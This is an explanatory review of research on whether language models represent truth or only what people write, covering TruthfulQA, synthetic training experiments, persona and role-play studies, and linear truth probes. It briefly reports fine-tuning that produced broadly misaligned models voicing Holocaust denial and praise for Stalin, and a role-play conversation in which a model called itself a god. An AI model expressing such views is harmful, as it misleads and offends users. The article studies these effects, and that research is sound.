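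In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post from January 2025, the TruthfulQA team accepted that larger models no longer scored worse, even among base models, but added that base models still scored substantially below chat models that did equally well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. But post-training doesn't always help. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% after training on human preferences, mostly during the first step, in which the model imitates example responses.

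These results refute the prediction that larger base models will keep getting worse, but the view doesn't require that prediction. If predicting text rewards repeating what people write, a better model should come closer to what people write, and people have written a lot to debunk many famous myths. A small model may learn to associate knuckle cracking with arthritis, while a larger one may also learn that pages that raise the question usually reject the myth. The benchmark can't settle this because nobody knows how often each answer appears in the training text. Its questions and reference answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them.

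Many questions in the multiple-choice version can also be answered from the options alone. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree can reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. Several of the wrong options are often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out is likely to be right. The wording also gives clues, as an audit of the benchmark, *judging by the cover*, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The TruthfulQA team responded with a version that pairs each true answer with one false answer of similar length and form. Nearly all models scored higher on this version than on the old one, which suggests that they had not been relying on the odd-one-out trick, though they may still have used clues in the wording.

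### What is true and what sounds true

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested more recent base models on misconceptions. They used the OLMo 3 and Apertus families, whose developers have released copies saved throughout pretraining. Each prompt contained obviously true or false claims with correct labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" labelled false. The model then had to label a final claim, which was either a common misconception, such as "Frogs are reptiles", or a surprising truth, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury". In the examples, the true claims were also the ones that sound true, so a model could pick up either pattern. Its label for the final claim shows which one it followed.

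Even late in pretraining, the models swung back and forth between labelling the claims by truth and labelling them by how true they sound, while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues saw the same behaviour on other tasks where a shallow pattern competes with a deeper one. On one arithmetic task, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging several neighbouring copies of the model reduced these swings but did not remove them. Larger models followed the deeper pattern more often.

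It's unlikely that a model learns that frogs are amphibians, forgets it and learns it again within a few weeks of training. It has probably learned both what is true and what sounds true, and small changes affect which one a prompt brings out. If so, base models have learned more than what sounds true, but continued pretraining doesn't reliably make them give true answers.

### Training on right and wrong answers at once

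Testing whether prediction favours truth over repetition requires knowing how often the training text gives each answer. Krestnikov controlled this exactly by training small transformers on mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution.

The problems cover arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the training text, the wrong solution contains a random slip that leads to an answer such as 2x + 11. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule. For brackets, the rule is to multiply only the first term, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5.

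Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. This is misleading when errors are random. Suppose there are 12 possible slips and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each slip about 4%. The correct solution is more probable in every comparison, although the model has no preference for it beyond its frequency. Krestnikov instead reports the correct solution's share of the total probability, which would be exactly 50% here.

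The choice of measure changes the result considerably:

| Parameters | Random errors: comparisons won by the correct solution | Random errors: correct solution's share | One false rule: correct solution's share, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

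For the largest of these models, the comparisons suggest a preference 37 points above chance, while the share is only 9 points above its 50% baseline. The low shares of the smallest models don't mean that they prefer errors, because small models spread probability over answers they have never seen. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on similar problems with only correct solutions, it still gave those solutions a share of only 64%. An 86-million-parameter model trained the same way gave them 99.7%.

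Models trained with the single false rule, which leaves the correct solution with no advantage, also solved fewer problems when they had to write out the answers. At 86 million parameters they got 35.5% right, compared with 52.8% for models trained with random errors. Some of that gap could also arise because random errors divide probability among different wrong answers, which can be enough to make the correct answer the most probable one.

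Krestnikov found the same lack of preference in ordinary prose. In half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov consistently replaced each name with another, such as "France" with "Japan" and "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models then assigned the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in 46 to 49% of comparisons. The comparison is fair because each paragraph has only one false version.

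### When a model can learn which error to expect

Popular errors often arise because a particular feature of a question prompts a particular mistake. They are not random, but they don't all follow one rule. Krestnikov's last experiment comes closest to this case. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was off by an amount from a fixed list of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which amount, so a model could learn which wrong answer to expect. The table below gives the correct solution's share on new problems, measured against the same set of possible errors in the first and last rows.

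| How the text chose the wrong answer | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By a digit in the problem | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The share seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error, rather than on whether a rule produced it. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share rose to 48–49%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, the models never learned the rule, and the share was about the same as for random errors.

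These models still gave the correct solution more probability than the particular wrong answer the rule picked out, so it would be too strong to say that they preferred the falsehood. The correct solution had 64 to 72% of the two answers' combined probability. Its overall share fell below half because the models also gave some probability to the other wrong answers. This could mean that they had moved towards the false system, or only that they were less sure of the correct answer, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which.

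### Withdrawn claims and one exception

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour truth because one compact rule generates all the true answers, making them easier to compress, and that this preference grows as the false system becomes more complicated. The main evidence was that the correct solution won 47% of comparisons when the text used one false rule and 79% when it used two. In the revised version, the correct solution's share hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The win rate had risen because the wrong answers were split between two rules. A second test made a single false rule more complicated by having it store up to 64 constants, and the share did not rise there either. Krestnikov withdrew the claim about complexity, as well as the claim that the preference for truth appears at every model size. He also withdrew the claim that models actively prefer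 consistent errors, because that result came from the false solutions being shorter.

The false rule that changed only the first multiplication was the exception at every model size, not just at 86 million parameters. The correct solution's share was always above 50% and reached 62.6% in the smallest model. The error may have stood out because the remaining steps were all correct given the first, but no experiment tests this. In a related variant, Krestnikov tied the problems to checks in other areas of mathematics, and the correct solution then won 60 to 71% of comparisons against a consistent rule. That would matter for real myths, which often conflict with other things people know. But Krestnikov measured this variant only by comparisons, so splitting could explain the result.

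These results come from small models trained for a short time, mostly on artificial mathematics. Even the largest model processed less than half of its training text. The results show that prediction alone doesn't have to favour truth, but they don't establish how a model trained on trillions of tokens handles a medical myth that conflicts with the rest of medicine.

### Frequency and formal style

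Real myths are often more common than their corrections, and in such cases the evidence supports the view that prediction rewards repetition. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on text in which 60% of solutions followed the false rule, it assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of comparisons. When 80% of solutions followed the false rule, it did so in 90% of comparisons.

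But when errors are random, a model can favor the correct answer more than its frequency would predict. With four different slips for every correct solution, a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%. The 86-million-parameter model gave it 31% when solutions had equal length. Errors might vary in the same way when people guess at a date they don't remember, whereas people who believe a myth nearly all make the same mistake.

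Models also respond to how a claim is written. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each. One set might give a person's birthplace in the style of a newspaper, and the other might give a different birthplace in the style of a novel. They trained Meta's Llama 2 7B on equal numbers of both, then tested which version of each fact it assigned a higher probability when the fact was stated in a short, plain sentence.

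The model preferred the newspaper's version to the novel's 63.9% of the time and to a social media post's 60.7% of the time. Scientific reports had a similar advantage, and neither they nor newspapers had an advantage over the other. The model preferred correct spelling to poor spelling 59.5% of the time. Newspapers kept their advantage over novels when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching styles. Two Chinese models showed the same preferences, and in the Pythia family the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

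Since the invented facts were equally common in both styles, frequency can't explain this directly. Li and colleagues suggest that a model learns which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of its training text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that disagreed about some of the people, and added neutral biographies that supported one group more often than the other. They then tested the model on different people, who each had one biography from each group and no neutral ones. The model favoured the group that had agreed with the majority elsewhere, and its preference was stronger when that group had agreed more often. The same method removed the preference for newspapers over novels, and reversed it when nine texts supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers.

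These experiments further trained pretrained models on artificial biographies, so they don't show directly how the original preference arose. Still, they give the repetition view a more plausible form. Instead of counting answers separately for every question, a model can learn which sources usually agree with the majority and favor their answers on questions where competing answers are equally common.

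### A question whose popular answer is wrong

Even when the popular answer is a myth, supporters of the truth-tracking view can reply that a model may learn the truth through co-occurrence, because a writer who rejects one myth is likely to reject others. An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose that 20% of health pages have careful writers and 80% have casual ones. Careful writers get ordinary questions right 99% of the time and reject any given myth 90% of the time. Casual writers get ordinary questions right 90% of the time but reject a myth only 10% of the time. Overall, 26% of pages get the knuckle question right and 74% repeat the myth. A good predictor that has already read part of a page would use it to update its estimate of the writer, and then its prediction about knuckles:

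| What the page has said so far | Chance that the writer is careful | Chance that the page rejects the knuckle myth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 26% |
| Right answers to five ordinary questions | 29% | 33% |
| Rejected one other myth | 69% | 65% |
| Rejected two other myths | 95% | 86% |

After a text rejects a single myth, the true answer becomes the more likely continuation, even though three quarters of all pages give the false one. So a model trained only to predict text can learn to give unpopular true answers if they appear together often enough.

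However, a model can't learn from this calculation that the careful writers are right. It finds two groups of writers who disagree, each fairly consistent, and predicts each group's answers. Like careful writers, people who think the moon landing was a hoax tend to reject several popular claims. A model could distinguish them from rheumatologists by their answers to ordinary questions, on which careful writers agree with everyone else and hoax believers perhaps agree less. The experiment with invented newspapers suggests that models can use this kind of track record. In the example above, though, the track record is weak evidence, since five right answers raise the chance of a correct answer about knuckles only from 26% to 33%. If careful writers share the popular error, the method fails completely, because no group of writers has the right answer.

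The reply also leaves the popular answer as the default. Given only a question about knuckles, the ideal predictor in this example assigns the myth a probability of 74%. The probability falls to 14% if the writer has already rejected two other myths on the page, only because the predictor's estimate of who is writing has changed.

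## The view that predicting text rewards modelling speakers

In the invented example of the health pages, the predictor favoured the unpopular true answer only by inferring what kind of writer had produced the page. On the third view, pretraining mainly teaches this kind of inference. People with beliefs and aims write the training text, so a model that infers who is writing will predict the next words better. Such a model doesn't need its own view on whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis if it can infer what the current writer thinks.

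### Writers with beliefs

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, and a third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small language model on them.

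An article by an A-type or B-type author is consistent, even though the encyclopaedia as a whole contradicts itself. To predict the rest of an article, the model has to infer the author's type from the beginning, and it learned to do so. A linear probe on its activations at the fifth token identified the type with 98% accuracy. That is the highest accuracy possible if each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, because an author who believes both sets will draw the first five propositions from a single set about one time in sixteen. When Andreas started the model from the average activations for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

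Nothing in this world makes A true and B false, and the model can predict every article as well as possible without treating either as true. Andreas argues that when people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition, and that beliefs belong only to the individual authors it is predicting.

However, real authors live in the same world and agree about most of it. A model could efficiently predict a rheumatologist, a grandparent and a novelist by storing one shared picture of the world and noting where each of them departs from it. The speaker view therefore has two versions. In the strong version, a truth direction marks what the current speaker believes, so its readings change with the speaker. In the weaker version, the model represents speakers' beliefs alongside a record that doesn't depend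 on who is speaking. That record could track either the truth or what most people write.

What a base model writes depends on who seems to be speaking. Andreas points to the prompts that Lin and colleagues used with GPT-3 on TruthfulQA. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the model was truthful on about 38% of the questions. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought about them carefully, raised this to 58%. A prompt containing conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. None of the prompts gave information about the questions, and the training text was the same each time, so how often each answer appears in that text can't explain the differences.

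### Simulators, roles and personas

The essay *Simulators*, published in 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern an animal's movement without having its goals. The essay likewise distinguishes the model, which it calls a simulator, from the speakers in its text, called simulacra, which appear and disappear as the text changes. Its "prediction orthogonality thesis" is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own. A better predictor therefore need not be more truthful, since greater ability also helps it predict people who are wrong.

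The blog Astral Codex Ten retells an anecdote from janus in which a user asked a GPT model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. On this account, the first response was only a continuation of a text that contained the question, not an attempt to answer it. Burns relied on the same effect when he suggested that a prompt could lead a model to infer that the text's writer was superhumanly well informed.

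In 2023, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues argued that it is better to understand a chatbot's behaviour as role-play than to attribute human mental states to it. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah apply a similar idea to the whole of training. A persona is a kind of speaker or writer whose manner and beliefs a model can infer from context and imitate. On their account, a model learns many personas in pretraining, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They talk freely about the Assistant's beliefs, as one would about a fictional character's, but are more cautious about ascribing beliefs to the model itself.

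Part of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from models that generalize oddly from narrow training. For example, a model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also says that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Both habits make sense if the training has taught the model that the Assistant is a nineteenth-century speaker. This shows that a clue about the speaker can change a model's answers on unrelated facts, but not whether its internal record of those facts has changed. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They also hold that good prediction requires factual knowledge and the ability to reason, so the personas presumably draw on knowledge that isn't specific to any one of them.

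### A cluster of truthful writers

If a model mostly learns about individual speakers, it is unclear why it would have any general notion of truth. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it acquires one because truthful writers resemble each other. Sources that are usually right, such as the BBC and the New York Times, may share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model could group them into a truthful persona and expect any member of the group to be right about new topics too. Such groups would be one source of truth co-occurrence, the tendency of true statements to appear alongside other true statements.

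Joshi and colleagues first tested the idea on Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. They fitted a probe to the model's activations while it read a TruthfulQA question, to predict whether its upcoming answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, was about 65%, which was better than guessing. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only have detected the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

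They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The questions are factually unrelated, so the model could not have learned the test answers from the training questions. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary questions did not help, which suggests that the improvement didn't come from practice at answering questions.

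However, the wording of true answers in TruthfulQA can reveal that they are true, so Joshi and colleagues also tested the models on 83 misconceptions from another benchmark. Fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, and each figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%. These results are clear evidence that untruthfulness carried over to the new questions, but weak evidence that truthfulness did.

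Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on equations by invented authors so that they could control the training text. Each equation began with a symbol for its author. Each operator had a "true" and a "false" meaning, so applying one to 3 and 2 might give 5 under one meaning and 1 under the other. In one version of the text, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different mix of operators.

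Both versions also included authors who used only three of the four operators, and the test measured what the network predicted for these authors on the fourth. When the training text included consistently truthful authors, the network predicted true answers on the fourth operator for authors who had been truthful on the other three, and false answers for those who had been untruthful. Without the consistently truthful authors, it mostly predicted false answers even for the most truthful of the three-operator authors, because the most similar author in the training text had used the false meaning of the fourth operator.

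Just before the network answered, one probe could read the true result from its activations with at least 92% accuracy, and another could read the false result with at least 79%, whichever author the equation named. Control probes for the result of an unrelated operation stayed below 50%. This suggests that the network computes both results and then selects the one that fits the author, as the weaker version of the speaker view would predict. But Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning to call true. As in the encyclopaedia, the network learned to distinguish groups of authors, and its activations give no sign that it represented either group as right.

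### How context moves a truth probe

Researchers have also decoded characters' beliefs separately from the facts in ordinary stories. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Zhu and colleagues using stories whose main character may be mistaken. Linear probes accurately read whether a belief was correct from the character's point of view and from an all-knowing observer's. Adjusting activations along these directions also improved the model's reasoning about what characters believe. Because the narrator determines the facts in these stories, the experiment shows that a model can distinguish two points of view, but it doesn't show that the model holds either of them.

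Schouten and colleagues tested how a truth probe's output for a statement depends on the text before it. In one of their prompts, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The proposed answer follows two premises, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there, which are labelled either "correct" or "incorrect". They fitted a probe to the base model Llama 2 7B using prompts without premises, then applied it to prompts with them. When the premises were labelled correct rather than incorrect, the average probability the probe gave to right answers rose from 0.59 to 0.78, and the average for wrong answers fell from 0.41 to 0.24.

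Relevant information should change anyone's judgement of an answer, so this result doesn't show that the probe tracks a speaker's beliefs. More troublingly, replacing the premises with random characters or unrelated statements moved the readings about as much, on average, as the real premises did. This effect was roughly half as large for a similar probe fitted to prompts that contained premises. These directions therefore respond to more than the truth of a statement, and a change in their readings doesn't necessarily mean that a speaker's beliefs have replaced the model's own.

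Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo 7B before and after instruction tuning, and found that the later layers of the tuned model depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct. They suggest that tuning made the model more likely to accept an earlier assertion even when it conflicted with the model's own assessment. One might have expected the opposite if base models simply adopted the beliefs of whoever was speaking.

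### Playing Darwin

The strong version of the speaker view predicts that a truth direction will follow a character's beliefs when a model plays that character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with 15 personas from the past. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each persona had 120 false statements the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and another 120 on similar topics they would have rejected.

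Sturgeon and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, and induced the personas in four ways. They described the character in a prompt, put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, or trained the model on 300 answers written in character (persona fine-tuning). For character training, a deeper method, they wrote a short statement of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fit the statement over its usual answers, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself.

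For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on bad medical advice. This kind of training produces broad misalignment, in which a model starts to express harmful views on unrelated subjects. They tested this copy on its own set of falsehoods, including denials of the Holocaust and praise for Stalin.

When asked about their name, birthplace and occupation, the prompted models answered in character every time and the persona fine-tuned models did so 98% of the time. To test whether the models had also changed internally, Sturgeon and colleagues fitted probes to simple true and false statements and rescaled the probes' scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also tested how firmly each model held to its false claims. In one test, they had the model assert a claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it defended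 the claim. In another, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of falsehoods towards "true" | Falsehoods defended | Later answers consistent with the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning that produces broad misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, false beliefs from the character's time scored 0.43, still below the midpoint, while statements accepted then and true today scored 0.86. When challenged, the model defended 65% of those true statements but only 14% of the false beliefs. It often withdrew a false belief while staying in character.

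The three shifts in the table are not quite comparable. The 0.12 for character training is how much further the believed falsehoods moved than the rejected ones at layer 30. At layer 56, where Sturgeon and colleagues measured the misaligned model, that difference was 0.20. The 0.28 for the misaligned model covers only the two of 13 categories of falsehood that moved most. The average shift across all 13 was about 0.11. The 56% defend rate, however, covers every category, including simple geography errors on which the probe barely moved. The misaligned model seems to have become more likely to defend its answers in general, so its defend rate is poor evidence of what it represents as true. The gap between character training and misalignment is therefore smaller than it looks in the table, although persona fine-tuning has much less effect than either.

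Describing the character in a prompt also affected the probe's scores. It lowered them for every kind of statement, but at layer 30 the drop for the character's false beliefs was only about half the drop for falsehoods the character would have rejected. Much of this effect may come from the biographical setting rather than the particular person. When Sturgeon and colleagues used biographical facts instead of a description, facts about the other 14 personas produced about three quarters of the effect of facts about the matching persona on Llama, but none of it on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

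If the truth direction marked the current speaker's beliefs, the aether statement should have scored about as high as an accepted truth when the model played Darwin. But under persona fine-tuning, the false beliefs stayed well below that level. The readings barely changed, as they should if predicting text rewards either tracking truth or repeating what people write. These results don't show which of those two views is right, because modern writers also reject the aether.

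The results also fit the weaker version of the speaker view. A separate probe distinguished the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95% accuracy, along a direction almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model therefore seems to have separate representations of what is true and what people of the time would have accepted. Character training is a partial exception. It also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, which suggests that enough training on a character can start to change what the model represents as true.

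### Conversations that reverse the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a much larger effect of role-play. They fitted a probe to the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B, also a post-trained model, as it processed "Yes" or "No" answers to factual questions. To keep the probe from simply detecting which answer the situation called for, they included prompts that told the model it was "opposite day" and it should answer everything wrongly. They then had the model read conversations in which it appeared to play a role.

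In one conversation, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the probe's readings for questions about chakras had reversed, so false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Its readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues take the rapid reversals as a sign of role-play rather than a change in what the model knows.

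These results fit the strong version of the speaker view better than the Darwin study does. The difference may arise because the conversations asserted the claims that Lampinen and colleagues then tested, whereas a prompt describing Darwin need not mention the aether. A probe that responds to what the text has just asserted, like those of Schouten and colleagues, could produce both results. No experiment has compared the two set-ups directly. Lampinen and colleagues tried only a few conversations, and there is no agreed answer to whether a language model is conscious. The reversals were somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

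Both role-play studies are only indirect evidence about what models learn in pretraining, because their main models had already learned to be an Assistant. On the persona selection account, a chatbot playing Darwin might be the Assistant playing Darwin, in which case the stable readings could reflect the Assistant's beliefs. A base model that continues one of Darwin's letters has no Assistant playing him, so its truth direction might follow Darwin's beliefs more closely. A more direct test would fit a probe to a base model and compare its scores for the aether statement after a page of Victorian physics and after a page from a modern textbook.

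## Whether probes read truth or something that goes with it

Testing a base model on Victorian physics would show whether a probe's readings follow the writer's beliefs, but not whether the probe reads truth. It might read something that usually goes with truth, such as likely wording or common opinion. Since 2023, researchers have separated truth from likely wording fairly well, but they have made much less progress in separating it from common opinion.

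### From numbers to Spanish words

Later work builds on or disputes the result of *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The paper studied versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All three are base models, so post-training can't explain the result.

Marks and Tegmark wrote statements so simple that the models had almost certainly learned whether they were true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Each dataset used one template and one topic, such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words or the sizes of numbers. Other datasets added "not" to these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or". This let them fit a probe to one dataset and test it on another with a different topic and wording.

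In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy, which they couldn't have done if they had only learned something about numbers. Probes transferred less well on the 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

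The most obvious alternative is that the probes detect likely text. In Llama 2 70B, the truth of statements about Spanish words had a correlation of 0.95 with the log probability the model gave them. But "not" reverses this relationship. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. For negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation was −0.89.

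Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. These probes worked on the ordinary Spanish statements but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be unlikely. The truth probes must therefore have detected something beyond the likelihood of the text.

To test whether the models use these directions, Marks and Tegmark showed them a few Spanish statements labelled true or false, followed by a new statement to label. They then shifted the activations at the end of the new statement along a probe's direction. In the table below, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled a false statement true as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse.

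| Statements used to find the direction | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Number comparisons, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely nonfactual text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is impressive because a direction found with statements about cities almost completely controlled judgements about Spanish. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for likely text had more effect than the one found with true and false comparisons of numbers. Marks and Tegmark ran this test only on ordinary statements about Spanish, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, so it can't distinguish between them. The evidence that probes don't just read likelihood comes from the classification results.

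The directions in the table are differences between the average activations for the two kinds of text. When Marks and Tegmark fitted the weights by logistic regression, the city direction classified the Spanish statements about as well, but its effects in the 13-billion-parameter model fell to 0.33 and 0.52. Two probes can therefore be similarly accurate even though the model relies on one direction much more than the other.

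Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they chose uncontroversial statements, they can't separate truth from being "commonly believed". Their results therefore don't resolve the disagreement between the first two views.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model should count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

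Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires them to fit together, so that a statement and its negation get opposite readings and two phrasings of the same claim get the same one. Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. For example, if the model relies on it, pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood should make the model less likely to recommend an umbrella to someone going out in the rain.

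No single standard is enough to show that a probe reads truth. Researchers can measure accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Coherence rules out too little, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent. Uniformity is partly for the researcher's convenience, since a model could track truth differently in each subject, so that nobody could read it across subjects. Use is hard to test because nobody fully knows how a model chooses its words. Better performance doesn't reveal what the model is doing with true beliefs either, since they help a liar as much as an honest speaker.

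Marks and Tegmark's probes do well on accuracy, and their interventions are some evidence of use. Coherence was already in doubt when they began.

### The word "not"

A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann had rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B, a base model. These probes were small neural networks instead of linear probes, trained on statements about animals, companies, chemical elements and similar topics. Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

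| Accuracy on scientific facts | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements without "not" | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated statements, no negations in training | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated statements, some negations in training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

The accuracies in the middle row are below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A probe that only detected whether the words belong together would give a statement and its negation the same score. If it classified 82% of ordinary statements correctly, it would classify 18% of their negations correctly. The actual figures lie between 18% and 50%, so word association probably explains part of what these probes had learned.

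The last row is more surprising, because those probes did little better than guessing even though they had trained on the ordinary version of every negated fact in the test, as well as on 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes. They worry more that researchers can easily add "not" to a dataset but can't remove every other property that coincides with truth.

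### Why a probe can get negations backwards

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained the failure by proposing that models have two directions related to truth. One, *g*, separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other, *q*, separates them one way in ordinary statements and the opposite way in negated ones.

In simplified form, the average difference between true and false activations is then *g* + *q* for ordinary statements and *g* − *q* for negated ones. A probe fitted to ordinary statements points along *g* + *q*. If *g* and *q* are perpendicular, the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is

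(*g* + *q*) · (*g* − *q*) = |*g*|² − |*q*|²

If *g* is longer than *q*, the probe still works on negations, though less well. If they have the same length, it can't distinguish true negations from false ones. If *q* is longer, the probe labels true negations false and false ones true.

"Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both score high along the second direction, *q*, because the first is a true ordinary statement and the second is a false negated one. So *q* behaves like a detector of whether Paris and France are associated, a feature that Marks and Tegmark had suggested might mislead a probe. They had also found that a probe transferred better when fitted to statements together with their opposites, as we would expect if *q* cancels out.

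Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in a base model, Llama 3 8B, and in three post-trained models from the Llama and Gemma families. A classifier using both directions distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. A reader of an online summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether the general direction might be a sum of narrower features that happened to work on the statements tested, and might fail on French text, for example. According to the reply, the experiments could not rule this out, but the direction had worked on new topics and new types of sentence.

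### A stage in the middle layers

Bürger and colleagues focused on a single layer of each model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined every layer of four post-trained models and found that the importance of the two directions changes as the model processes a statement.

Their main example was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe fitted to statements about cities was almost perfect on other statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. At layer 7, *q* accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and *g* for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers, *g* was dominant and the probe handled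 negations well.

The formula predicts this pattern when *q* starts out longer than *g* and then shrinks. This suggests that the model first represents the association between Paris and France, and only later processes "not". Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a temporary stage in the computation and not how models represent truth in general.

Base models seem to go through a similar stage. Marks and Tegmark found that in the early layers of Llama 2 13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities was opposite for ordinary and negated statements. The two directions then became perpendicular and finally aligned. Scale had a similar effect. The directions for statements with "larger" and "smaller" were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter one.

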